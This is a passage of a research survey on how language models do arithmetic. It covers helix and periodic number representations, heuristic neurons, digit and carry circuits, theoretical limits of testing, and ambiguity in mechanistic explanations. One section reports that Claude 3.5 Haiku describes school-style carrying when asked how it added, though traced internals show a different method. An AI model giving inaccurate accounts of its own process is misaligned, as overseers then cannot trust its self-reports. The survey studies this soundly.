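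The researchers also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, using saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would keep their roles to the end supplied an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign of a competing mechanism. They also found no late switch like the one in grokking. However, the finished model got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right on these prompts, so its training history may be weak evidence of how a model learns to add well.

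### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the way a model represents one number. They did most of their detailed work on GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters and simpler neurons than Llama's. Its representations of whole numbers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a component that grows roughly in proportion to the number. A curve that goes round while it climbs is a helix, like a spiral staircase. The one that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose has several circles that share a single climb:

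*h*(*a*) ≈ *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*₁), sin(2π*a*/*T*₁), …, cos(2π*a*/*T*₄), sin(2π*a*/*T*₄)]

Here *h*(*a*) is the model's representation of the number *a*, and the periods *T*₁ to *T*₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. *C* is a matrix of fitted weights that turns the nine values in brackets into the model's activations. The circle with period 10 records the last digit, so 68 is eight tenths of the way round it. On the circle with period 100, 68 is 68 hundredths of the way round.

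To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers patched it into the model's activations. For example, while the model computes 20 + 31, they replace its activations for 20 with the helix's version of 45. If the helix holds the information that matters, the logit for 76 should rise. The table gives the average rise for GPT-J at the most responsive layer. The comparison summary comes from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. It also has nine dimensions but doesn't assume a circular structure.

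| Task | Real activations | Helix | Nine-dimensional summary | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix reproduced most of the effect of the real activations and outperformed the general summary. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just any data. Multiplication and division seem to need something that the helix leaves out.

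GPT-J adds in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the equals sign. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. This resembles the clock procedure in small networks, except that the addition is ordinary instead of modular. Adding on a circle requires no carrying. On the circle with period 100, 47 and 55 add up to 102 hundredths of a turn, which ends at the position for 2.

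Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but the pizza procedure shows that a network can compute the sum from two angles in another way. Their evidence is therefore stronger for how the model represents the sum than for how it computes it. The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum accounted for less of the model's behaviour than in GPT-J or Pythia. They think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its neurons multiply two signals.

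A model could add numbers by their positions along a line only if the line were extremely precise. The best straight line through GPT-J's number representations had an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The circles with short periods separate neighbouring numbers that a slightly noisy line would confuse.

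GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with this account. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too high or too low. A failure to carry would produce answers 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and these errors were not significantly more common on such sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors of 10 to the last stage, in which the logits rise and fall with a period of 10 and so also favour the numbers 10 away from the right answer.

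### The same neurons for sums, months and word problems

Llama 3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it answers "What month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition rather than by moving six places round that circle. It treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February.

They showed this by swapping activations between tasks, using subspaces found with distributed alignment search. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, it tended to answer 14. Two questions with the same answer, "September", could produce different numbers, 9 and 21, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. Even when the model got a question wrong, such as "twenty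 months after October", the swap revealed the correct sum of 30 in 63% of cases, and those errors arose when the model converted the number to a month.

The addition happens largely in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons there, about 0.2% of the layer, that write to the subspace holding the sum. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. Almost all the neurons that matter for addition with months, weekdays and hours are among these 28.

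The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron contributes an arrow of a certain length on the circle for its period, and the arrows in a group add up to an arrow that points to the correct position. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows on the circle with period 10 together point to 2, the last digit of 22. The group with period 2 has two neurons, which separate odd sums from even ones. Without them, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the correct answer.

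Llama's neurons multiply two signals, as Kantamneni and Tegmark noted. In the tasks with months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal from the starting point and the other from the number to add. The identities in the clock procedure need such products. In ordinary addition, though, both signals in every neuron depend on both numbers. Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons compute those identities. They studied only one model and only addition, not questions such as "four months before July". They may have missed neurons with longer periods, because the model did worst with the 28 alone when both numbers were large.

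In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether a model uses the same neurons from the bag of heuristics when a problem is written in different ways. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and selected those that ranked high in all three. For addition and subtraction, the models kept nearly all of their performance when the researchers left these shared neurons alone and fixed the other neurons in the later layers at their average values. Switching off the shared neurons hurt performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons chosen at random.

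A model can still succeed in one format and fail in another. Llama 3-8B got 97% of multiplication problems right when they were written as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures on addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those on multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

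They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits for each format. The shared neurons are good evidence that the formats use a common route to the answer. The corrections are harder to interpret. Late neurons from a successful run already carry information about the right answer, so copying them partly copies that answer. The original mistake could therefore have happened earlier, for instance when the model misread a word problem.

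The same study casts doubt on the precision of the heuristic labels. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families of heuristic in all three formats, although the overlap was well above chance. Either the other neurons do somewhat different things in different formats, or the labels only approximate what they do.

### One subtraction, described in two ways

The problem 226 − 68 shows how separate cues can together narrow the options to one answer. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. A cue for a last digit of 8 leaves 158, 168 and 178. A cue with period 50, which favours 8, 58, 108, 158 and so on, then leaves only 158.

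This example combines findings from different studies. Nikankin and colleagues found the range neuron in subtraction problems, and their types of heuristic include digit cues. The cue with period 50 comes from the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found. Nobody has shown that a Llama model solves this problem with these three cues.

Real cues also come in degrees. Suppose the range cue gives 1 point to every number between 150 and 180, and the other two cues give each number the cosine of its distance from 158 round their circles:

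| Candidate | Range cue | Period 10 | Period 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 159 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 2.80 |
| 168 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 2.31 |
| 178 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 1.19 |
| 208 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The cue with period 50 barely distinguishes 158 from 159, but the one with period 10 separates them better. Neither distinguishes 158 from 208, so the answer needs the range cue as well. A fourth cue with period 2 would subtract a point from 159 and add one to 158, much as the odd and even neurons do in Llama.

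One could describe the cue for a last digit of 8 either as a heuristic about remainders, since it picks out numbers that leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 10, or as a periodic feature that peaks at 8. Some of Nikankin and colleagues' examples fit both descriptions. An addition neuron that they label "tens digit 6" most strongly promotes 164, 163, 464, 363 and 63, which all lie close together on a circle with period 100. Another neuron responds when either number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so it has period 5.

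Such labels are common. Naganna and colleagues examined the neurons that Llama 3-8B uses for addition in all three formats. For problems in symbols, they counted 808 labels for digit patterns in the result, 596 for its remainders and 387 for its range. One neuron can have several labels. Most digit patterns and all remainders repeat at regular intervals, so "modulo heuristics" and "periodic features" seem to be largely two names for the same thing, at least in addition. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features are involved but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

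Nikankin and colleagues found no neurons for remainders on division by 16 or more, whereas Feucht and colleagues found groups with periods of 20 and 50. This apparent conflict may come from Nikankin and colleagues' matching procedure, which depends on which problems activate a neuron most. If a neuron's activation follows a smooth wave with period 50, it is almost as high one step from the peak as at the peak (0.99 against 1). A little noise would then fill the neuron's list of top problems with neighbouring remainders, and the neuron would fail the test.

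Other differences, such as which periods the model uses, are harder to explain as a choice of words. Nikankin and colleagues show a subtraction neuron that promotes results divisible by 8, most strongly 192, 384, 288 and 576. The decimal set of periods that Feucht and colleagues found does not include 8. If many important neurons are like this one, the circles are an incomplete account, at least for subtraction.

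The circles also do not encode the hundreds. Every period in the set divides 100, so 58, 158 and 258 get identical scores on all of them. Something else has to supply the hundreds, such as range neurons or the steadily growing part of the helix. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. They suggest this happens because the model never needs to represent the hundreds for sums about months.

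The accounts also differ on whether the neurons' votes follow a common rule, which they would not in a bag of heuristics. In Feucht and colleagues' account, each group of neurons does the same calculation with a different period, as the separate circles do in a pizza network. The whole set would then have a short description, even though no neuron is reliable alone. To test this, researchers could replace the neurons' values with ones generated by a single rule and measure how much accuracy remains. Kantamneni and Tegmark did something similar for 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, and their formulas preserved about 75% of the performance that the real values gave. But they fitted 27 separate numbers to each neuron, so the result shows that the neurons follow waves but not that one rule sets those waves.

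The studies may also describe different stages of the computation. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24 of Llama 3-8B. In Llama 3.1-8B, the sum of two numbers is already present after layer 18. If subtraction works similarly, the neuron in layer 24 might detect a property of an answer that earlier layers have computed, and help to turn that answer into a token. Switching it off would lower accuracy whether it did this or the subtraction itself, so the ablation experiments do not show which role it has. A researcher could change the stored result after layer 18 and see whether the neuron responds to the new result or to the original numbers.

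### Digits and carries

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, offer another description, in which separate sets of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. They looked for neurons whose activations distinguish between the single-digit sums in one column, such as 7 + 1. Then they copied the activations of one set from one problem into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578, and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the activations of the units neurons from the second problem into the first should change only the last digit, giving 573.

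In Llama 3-8B, the swap produced exactly the predicted change in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the much larger Llama 3-70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Changes to other digits were much less common, so the sets are fairly specific. They are also large, since on average about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3-8B belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

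Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristics may be fragments of these digit circuits. In a small informal check, they found a neuron for even results among the units neurons and one for results between 900 and 999 among the hundreds neurons. The digit-circuit account also overlaps with the periodic account, because the last digit repeats every 10 numbers and the tens digit every 100.

The digit and circle accounts differ on how a model carries. A circuit that adds only the tens digits of 47 and 55 gets 9 and needs a separate signal to change it to 0. A circle with period 100 reaches the right position without this signal. Baeumel and colleagues tested this by copying units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. The model mostly shifted towards 572, with the tens unchanged, rather than 582. They take this as evidence that the model handles carries separately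 from the digits. But the experiment fits both accounts, because the researchers did not alter the neurons on a circle with period 100, and those neurons would also leave the tens unchanged.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose that models writing one digit at a time look only one column ahead for carries, like the imaginary network described earlier. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so such a model has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

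The researchers calculate that this heuristic would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, assuming all 19 possible column totals are equally likely. But 9 is the most common total, so the figure for random sums is only about 95%. Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B came close to this, scoring 92% and 94% without an example in the prompt. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, which is too high for a model that looks only one column ahead on random sums, so it probably also uses digits further to the right. Still, the models had the most trouble with sums where the heuristic can go wrong, which are those where the next column adds up to 9.

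An intervention on Gemma-2-9B supports the idea that the next column supplies the carry. The researchers copied the tens neurons from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry, into 347 + 231. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8.

Llama 3 writes three digits at a time but shows the same weakness between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, the first token of the answer is 223, and the last digit of that token depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply for sums of this kind. A model could therefore use something like circles within a token and a short look-ahead between tokens.

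Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain carry errors without a fixed limit on look-ahead. They studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. The carry into any column is the whole-number part of this quantity:

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the total of the digits one column to the right, *r*₂ the total two columns to the right, and so on. For the hundreds in 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. If so, it would make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number.

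Both explanations predict errors on 147 + 255, but for different reasons. A model that looks one column ahead follows a heuristic that leaves out necessary information. A model with a noisy estimate of Φ represents the right quantity too imprecisely, which is closer to a failure of performance than of competence. Sums of three-digit numbers whose tens digits add up to 9 could distinguish the two explanations. A model that looks only one column ahead cannot take the units digits into account when deciding whether to carry into the hundreds, so it should carry equally often whether they add up to 0, 9 or 18. A model with a noisy estimate should do worst when the units digits add up to 9 or 10, where Φ is 0.99 or 1.00, and better when they add up to 0 or 18.

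### A model's account of its own addition

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes two parallel paths that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add numbers. An approximate path estimates the size of the result, and an exact path works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the approximate path arrives at about 92, while the exact path uses a stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

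These are the same kinds of cue as the range and the last digit in 226 − 68. If the approximate path is off by less than 5 either way, these two cues are enough to determine the answer. The last-digit path is like a small lookup table, since there are only 100 pairs of digits to store. Combining the two paths requires no explicit carry, because the estimated total already includes the extra ten.

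When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method taught in school: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The method is correct, but it does not match the paths the researchers traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add through the adjustments that made its answers more accurate. Training to predict text rewards plausible explanations and correct answers, whether or not the explanation describes how the model reached the answer.

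Claude's explanation therefore shows that it can state a correct procedure for addition, as Hills requires, but is poor evidence that it used that procedure. Checking that the stated method leads to the model's answer, as Beger and colleagues did with visual puzzles, would not show which method Claude used, because carrying the one and combining two paths both give 95.

The mismatch concerns an explanation the model gave after it answered. If a model instead writes "carry the 1" before it reaches the answer, those words become part of the input for its next steps and can affect the result. Researchers can test whether they do by changing the written carry and seeing whether the final answer changes.

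## What behaviour and internals can prove: results from theory

The studies of addition in Llama tested samples of problems, and several accounts fit the results. Theoretical work in statistics and computer science helps show how much such evidence can prove, whether it comes from a network's answers or its activations.

### Heuristic algorithms and random tests

Computer scientists have a formal definition of a heuristic algorithm, which Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) give in *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of how hard problems are on typical inputs. It covers problems with a yes-or-no answer. An algorithm *A* is a heuristic algorithm with error probability at most *δ* if, for every input size *n*,

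Pr[ *A*(*x*; *n*) ≠ *L*(*x*) ] ≤ *δ*(*n*), with *x* drawn at random from *D*ₙ

Here *L*(*x*) is the correct answer for input *x*, and *D*ₙ is the distribution of inputs of size *n*. The algorithm may be wrong on some inputs, as long as they rarely occur.

Bogdanov and Trevisan also define an errorless heuristic algorithm, which never gives a wrong answer but may output "fail" on a share *δ* of inputs. For random pairs of numbers up to 999, a procedure that compares lengths and then first digits, and outputs "fail" if both match, is errorless with a *δ* of about 9%. If it picks the first number whenever it would have output "fail", it becomes an ordinary heuristic algorithm with a *δ* of about 4.5%.

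The definition applies to a whole procedure, regardless of how it works. A bag of heuristics, a lookup table that covers 99% of cases and a compact algorithm with a rare bug could all qualify with the same *δ*. Like any accuracy figure, *δ* depends on the distribution.

There is a distribution of inputs on which, for any problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check), an efficient algorithm that did well would imply an efficient algorithm that is right on every input. A tester would want such a distribution, but could use only one that an efficient program can sample from. Bogdanov and Trevisan mostly study distributions of this kind, and for these nobody has found a general way to get from good average performance to correctness on every input. They report a proof that, for the hardest problems in NP, this link cannot be established by one broad type of argument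 unless a standard conjecture is false.

In practice a tester doesn't know *δ* and has to estimate it from a sample. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have seen no complications in *n* cases use about 3/*n* as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the probability of one. The rule follows because a network with error rate *p* answers *n* random questions correctly in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *n* = 10,000 and *p* = 0.03%. A network that makes no errors in 10,000 random trials therefore has an error rate below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Ten times as many trials would lower the limit to about 0.003%, but random sampling never brings it to zero.

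The limit also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way. Suppose a network picks the larger of two seven-digit numbers using only their first six digits, and guesses when all six match. Only about one random pair in a million has six matching digits, so the network has a 99.5% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 random pairs. On pairs such as 5,123,461 and 5,123,467, it scores 50%. To be certain that a network is right on every input, a researcher has to test them all or use facts about the network's internals, as Gross and colleagues did in their compact proofs.

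### Exact procedures with few steps

The language models that tracked shuffles failed abruptly on sequences longer than those they had trained on. Such a failure might suggest that a network has learned heuristics instead of an algorithm, but Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, give reasons to doubt that inference. An automaton, in their sense, is a process with a finite number of states in which each input determines the next state:

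*q*ₜ = *f*(*q*ₜ₋₁, *σ*ₜ)

Here *q*ₜ is the state after *t* inputs, *σ*ₜ is the latest input, and *f* is the rule for moving between states. A light switch, for example, has two states, and each input either toggles it or leaves it alone. If the light is off at first, it is on whenever the number of toggles so far is odd.

As with shuffles, a transformer that applied the rule once per layer would need 100 layers for 100 inputs. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution that reproduces the automaton exactly, but whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. To exclude networks that simply store the answer to every possible sequence, they look for shortcuts in which the width of the layers also stays moderate. They prove four main results:

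- Every automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the length. It merges neighbouring steps in pairs, as some of the models that tracked shuffles did.
- Many automata have a shortcut whose number of layers doesn't depend on the length at all. The proof uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which breaks these automata down into counters that wrap round and simple memory units, much as whole numbers break down into primes.
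- Two layers are enough to track a position on a line with a wall at each end.
- For the remaining automata, such as one that tracks reorderings of five objects, no fixed number of layers works for every length, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The light switch task needs only one layer. Attention adds up the toggles, and the neurons compute whether the total is odd. The network is right on every sequence of up to 100 inputs if the neurons give the right answer for each total from 0 to 100. In the researchers' construction, the neurons in effect memorise these answers and have no general method for telling odd from even.

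Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. The light switch alone has about 10^30 possible sequences, and each network was trained on at most a million, so it could not have memorised them all.

The networks did much worse outside their training conditions. In the training sequences for the light switch, each input had a 50% chance of being a toggle, so the number of toggles per sequence clustered around 50. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed that chance or tested numbers of toggles that were rare in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, which reads one input at a time and updates a running summary, kept perfect accuracy on these tests. So did transformers trained to output each intermediate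 state and to attend mainly to recent ones.

A random test could easily miss such a weakness. A network that was wrong whenever the total exceeded 70 would fail on only about one random sequence in 62,000, so it would have an 85% chance of making no errors in 10,000 trials.

In most writing on machine learning, a "shortcut" is an unintended regularity such as word overlap. The shortcuts in these proofs are exact, but Liu and colleagues point out that an exact shortcut can turn into the other kind. A network that counts toggles relies on their total, which the step-by-step algorithm never computes. If training covers only some totals, the network learns the shortcut incompletely and fails on other totals, much as a network that relies on an unintended regularity would.

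This weakens the contrast between shortcuts and algorithms. "Count the toggles, then check whether the total is odd" is a sound, compact procedure, even in a network that carries out the second step correctly only for familiar totals. Failure on longer inputs is not enough to distinguish that network from one that runs a bag of heuristics. The pattern of errors may help, since a network that counts should fail on unusual totals regardless of the order of the toggles. It is therefore more informative to ask which intermediate quantities a network computes, and over what range it handles each correctly. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their trained networks used exactly the procedures in the proofs, and they managed to interpret only a few simple networks.

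### Several explanations for one network

Finding out which quantities a network computes means looking inside it, and there too several answers may fit the evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to check possible explanations exhaustively. In their main example, the network has two inputs, *A* and *B*, and must output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, a task known as XOR. Many algorithms do this, including these two:

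- (*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)
- (*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*)

The two algorithms always give the same output but compute different intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, both expressions in brackets are true in the first algorithm and false in the second.

The network had two inner layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for logical operations that fitted the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate values. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, even when the researchers swapped activations between inputs, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

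Larger networks had more explanations. As the inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts treat the same algorithm in two parts of a network as two incompatible explanations. The location may not matter to someone who wants to know whether the network runs a compact algorithm or a bag of heuristics. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups circuits that share an interpretation and treats each group as one implementation. But the XOR network fitted two different algorithms, not just many circuits, so grouping circuits does not settle which algorithm it runs.

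XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few cases on which to test an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of logical operations a network was trained on at once from one to four, the number of explanations fell. Adding more operations made no significant difference. Richer tasks may therefore reduce the number of explanations that fit. However, the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

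### When the mapping does the computing

Distributed alignment search looks for an algorithm's intermediate values along directions in activation space. Causal abstraction, the theory behind it, does not require directions and lets a researcher use any reversible function to translate between activations and the algorithm's values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any such function is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions a researcher can match any network perfectly to any algorithm.

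One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough function can then identify the input from the activations and compute any intermediate value the algorithm requires. Another assumption is that suitable activations can make the network produce any output. When a researcher swaps an intermediate value, the function can therefore produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. The network matches the algorithm because the function does the computing, much as a large probe can learn a task by itself.

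Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia models, using a task in which the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. With flexible functions, they matched an algorithm for the task to a model with random parameters, and the model gave the predicted answer in 100% of swaps. The model had learned nothing, so the perfect score was not evidence that it knew the algorithm. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. On Geiger and colleagues' four-item puzzle, flexible functions scored over 80% on untrained networks.

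The proof does not overturn the earlier results on comparing quantities and adding months, because those searches used only linear subspaces, which rule out this trick. But it shows how much those results depend on the assumption that models store the relevant values linearly. A linear search can miss a value stored in some other way, but if the researcher allows more flexible functions to find it, a good score no longer means much. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks, and they cite growing evidence that models store some things non-linearly.

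In their experiments, simpler functions became enough for a perfect score as the Pythia models trained. The complexity of the simplest function that achieves one may therefore be informative about a network even when the score is not.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The most direct remedy is to restrict the mapping. An untrained network is also a useful control, because if the same search succeeds on a network with random parameters, success is little evidence of what training has produced.

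Researchers can also require an explanation to give correct predictions on inputs they did not use to find it. A mapping that has only memorised its examples should fail this test, but one that has learned to run the whole algorithm would still pass. New inputs are most useful when two explanations give different predictions for them, as the two explanations of carry errors do for some sums. The two XOR algorithms give the same output on all four inputs, so researchers could distinguish them only by changing the network's activations.

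Some researchers take the pragmatic view, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on one task supports conclusions about another only if it rules out mechanisms that would succeed on the first and fail on the second. The rule "more digits wins" predicts a network's answers perfectly on numbers of different lengths, whether or not the network can also compare 512 with 587. Someone who relied on that explanation for numbers of the same length would need to know which mechanism the network has.

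Preferring shorter descriptions helps in some cases. The description of a network should include the mapping, so a mapping that recomputes the entire algorithm does not shorten it. The preference also favours a rule for comparing digits over a table of 498,501 answers. It is less helpful for choosing between explanations of similar length. Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it contains one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. But large differences in length matter more than small ones when deciding whether a network has a table, a bag or a compact algorithm.

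Whatever criteria researchers choose, their methods rest on further assumptions, which *Position* (2026) urges them to disclose. It lists three for activation patching: that the chosen parts include every route by which the network produces the behaviour, that patching does not activate dormant circuits, and that the measured score reflects the property of interest. If one of these fails, patching can still show that changing certain activations alters the answer, but the failure would undermine the claim that the network normally uses those activations to do the task.

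### Heuristics and algorithms at different levels

Two explanations may seem to conflict only because they describe a system at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr, building on work with Tomaso Poggio in the 1970s, distinguished three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes how it represents the problem and what steps it takes. The implementation level describes how its physical parts carry out those steps. A pocket calculator and a person with a pencil can solve the same problem with different algorithms, and two calculators can run the same algorithm on different chips. In a trained network, researchers usually treat neurons and attention heads as the implementation.

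At the implementation level, a collection of heuristics can carry out an exact algorithm. Suppose the network for the light switch has 100 neurons, and neuron n is active when the number of toggles is at least n. Odd-numbered neurons add 1 to the score for "odd", and even-numbered neurons subtract 1. Five toggles activate neurons 1 to 5, which add 3 and subtract 2, so the score is 1. A sixth toggle also activates neuron 6, which lowers the score to 0.

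Each vote is a poor rule on its own, since "at least five toggles, so odd" is wrong for 6, 8 and 10. Someone who studied the neurons one at a time could correctly report a set of crude threshold rules, and someone who studied the whole layer could correctly report that the network counts toggles and checks whether the total is odd. The neuron-level description would also explain a failure that the other leaves out. If training had set up only the first 70 neurons, the network would give every odd total above 70 a score of 0 and call it even.

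An exact algorithm can also serve as a heuristic. A network might use one to check whether every word of one sentence appears in another, and then treat the result as its answer to whether the second sentence implies the first. This would be an algorithm for word overlap but a heuristic for implication. "Heuristic" therefore has a clear meaning only relative to a task, and a description of a network's parts may differ from a description of what they do together.

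Part of the disagreement about Llama's addition may be between descriptions at different levels, with neurons for ranges and remainders carrying out a calculation on circles. But accounts at different levels still have to be consistent. If Llama adds angles, a researcher who changes one of the angles should be able to predict how its neurons respond. Marr's distinction does not undermine the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level.

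### Should interpretation start from behaviour?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that many researchers look at the wrong level when they examine a language model's activations or circuits to find out whether it has something like beliefs, desires or intentions. They argue that these methods are too fragile to answer such questions, and that researchers should ground their interpretations in what models do.

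The results on mappings give this argument some support, since a method that finds an algorithm in an untrained network could presumably find a belief there too. Words like "belief" also get much of their ordinary meaning from behaviour. The argument is less persuasive about procedures. Block's conversation machine gives sensible answers by looking them up, and no record of its conversations would reveal this. In practice, the 270 small networks that sorted brackets showed that a good test score may reveal little about the rule a network follows.

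Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi are more optimistic about internal methods. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. If so, an explanation of a particular network can be right or wrong, not just more or less useful to researchers. The XOR network shows that passing the existing tests is not enough to establish that an explanation is right. This doesn't refute their view, because those tests may be too weak to identify the right explanation.

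Recent work on neurons gives some grounds for optimism. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were interpretable, but nearly all became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data. Cammarata concludes that earlier researchers mistook the effects of design faults and weak tools for a basic tendency of networks to mix unrelated concepts. But understanding individual neurons is not enough to show how a network combines them. For example, researchers have labelled many of Llama's arithmetic neurons and still disagree about whether a common rule unites them.

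Two of the main groups that study internals have moved away from seeking complete accounts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to that difficulty, such as the growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour and the risk that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it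 down.

The difficulty of explaining large models is weak evidence about what they have learned. If a model works mainly by adding up very many separate heuristics, any complete account of it would have to be extremely long. But a model that runs compact algorithms could be just as hard to explain if each algorithm is spread over many neurons that also have other functions.

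## Evidence from large models in everyday and scientific use

Most people judge a large model by what it does for them. The results seem to conflict, but they come from different models working under very different conditions. In 2025, leading language models often failed to add two long numbers. In 2026, AI systems helped settle famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI-rithmetic* that people expect the two skills to go together because arithmetic is part of the foundation for harder mathematics.

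### Sums of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues gave several models prompts of the form "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested each model on 10,000 sums, using 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They accepted a response if any number in it was the correct sum. Even with this lenient marking, the accuracy of every model without a calculating tool fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models were already making some errors at 20 digits.

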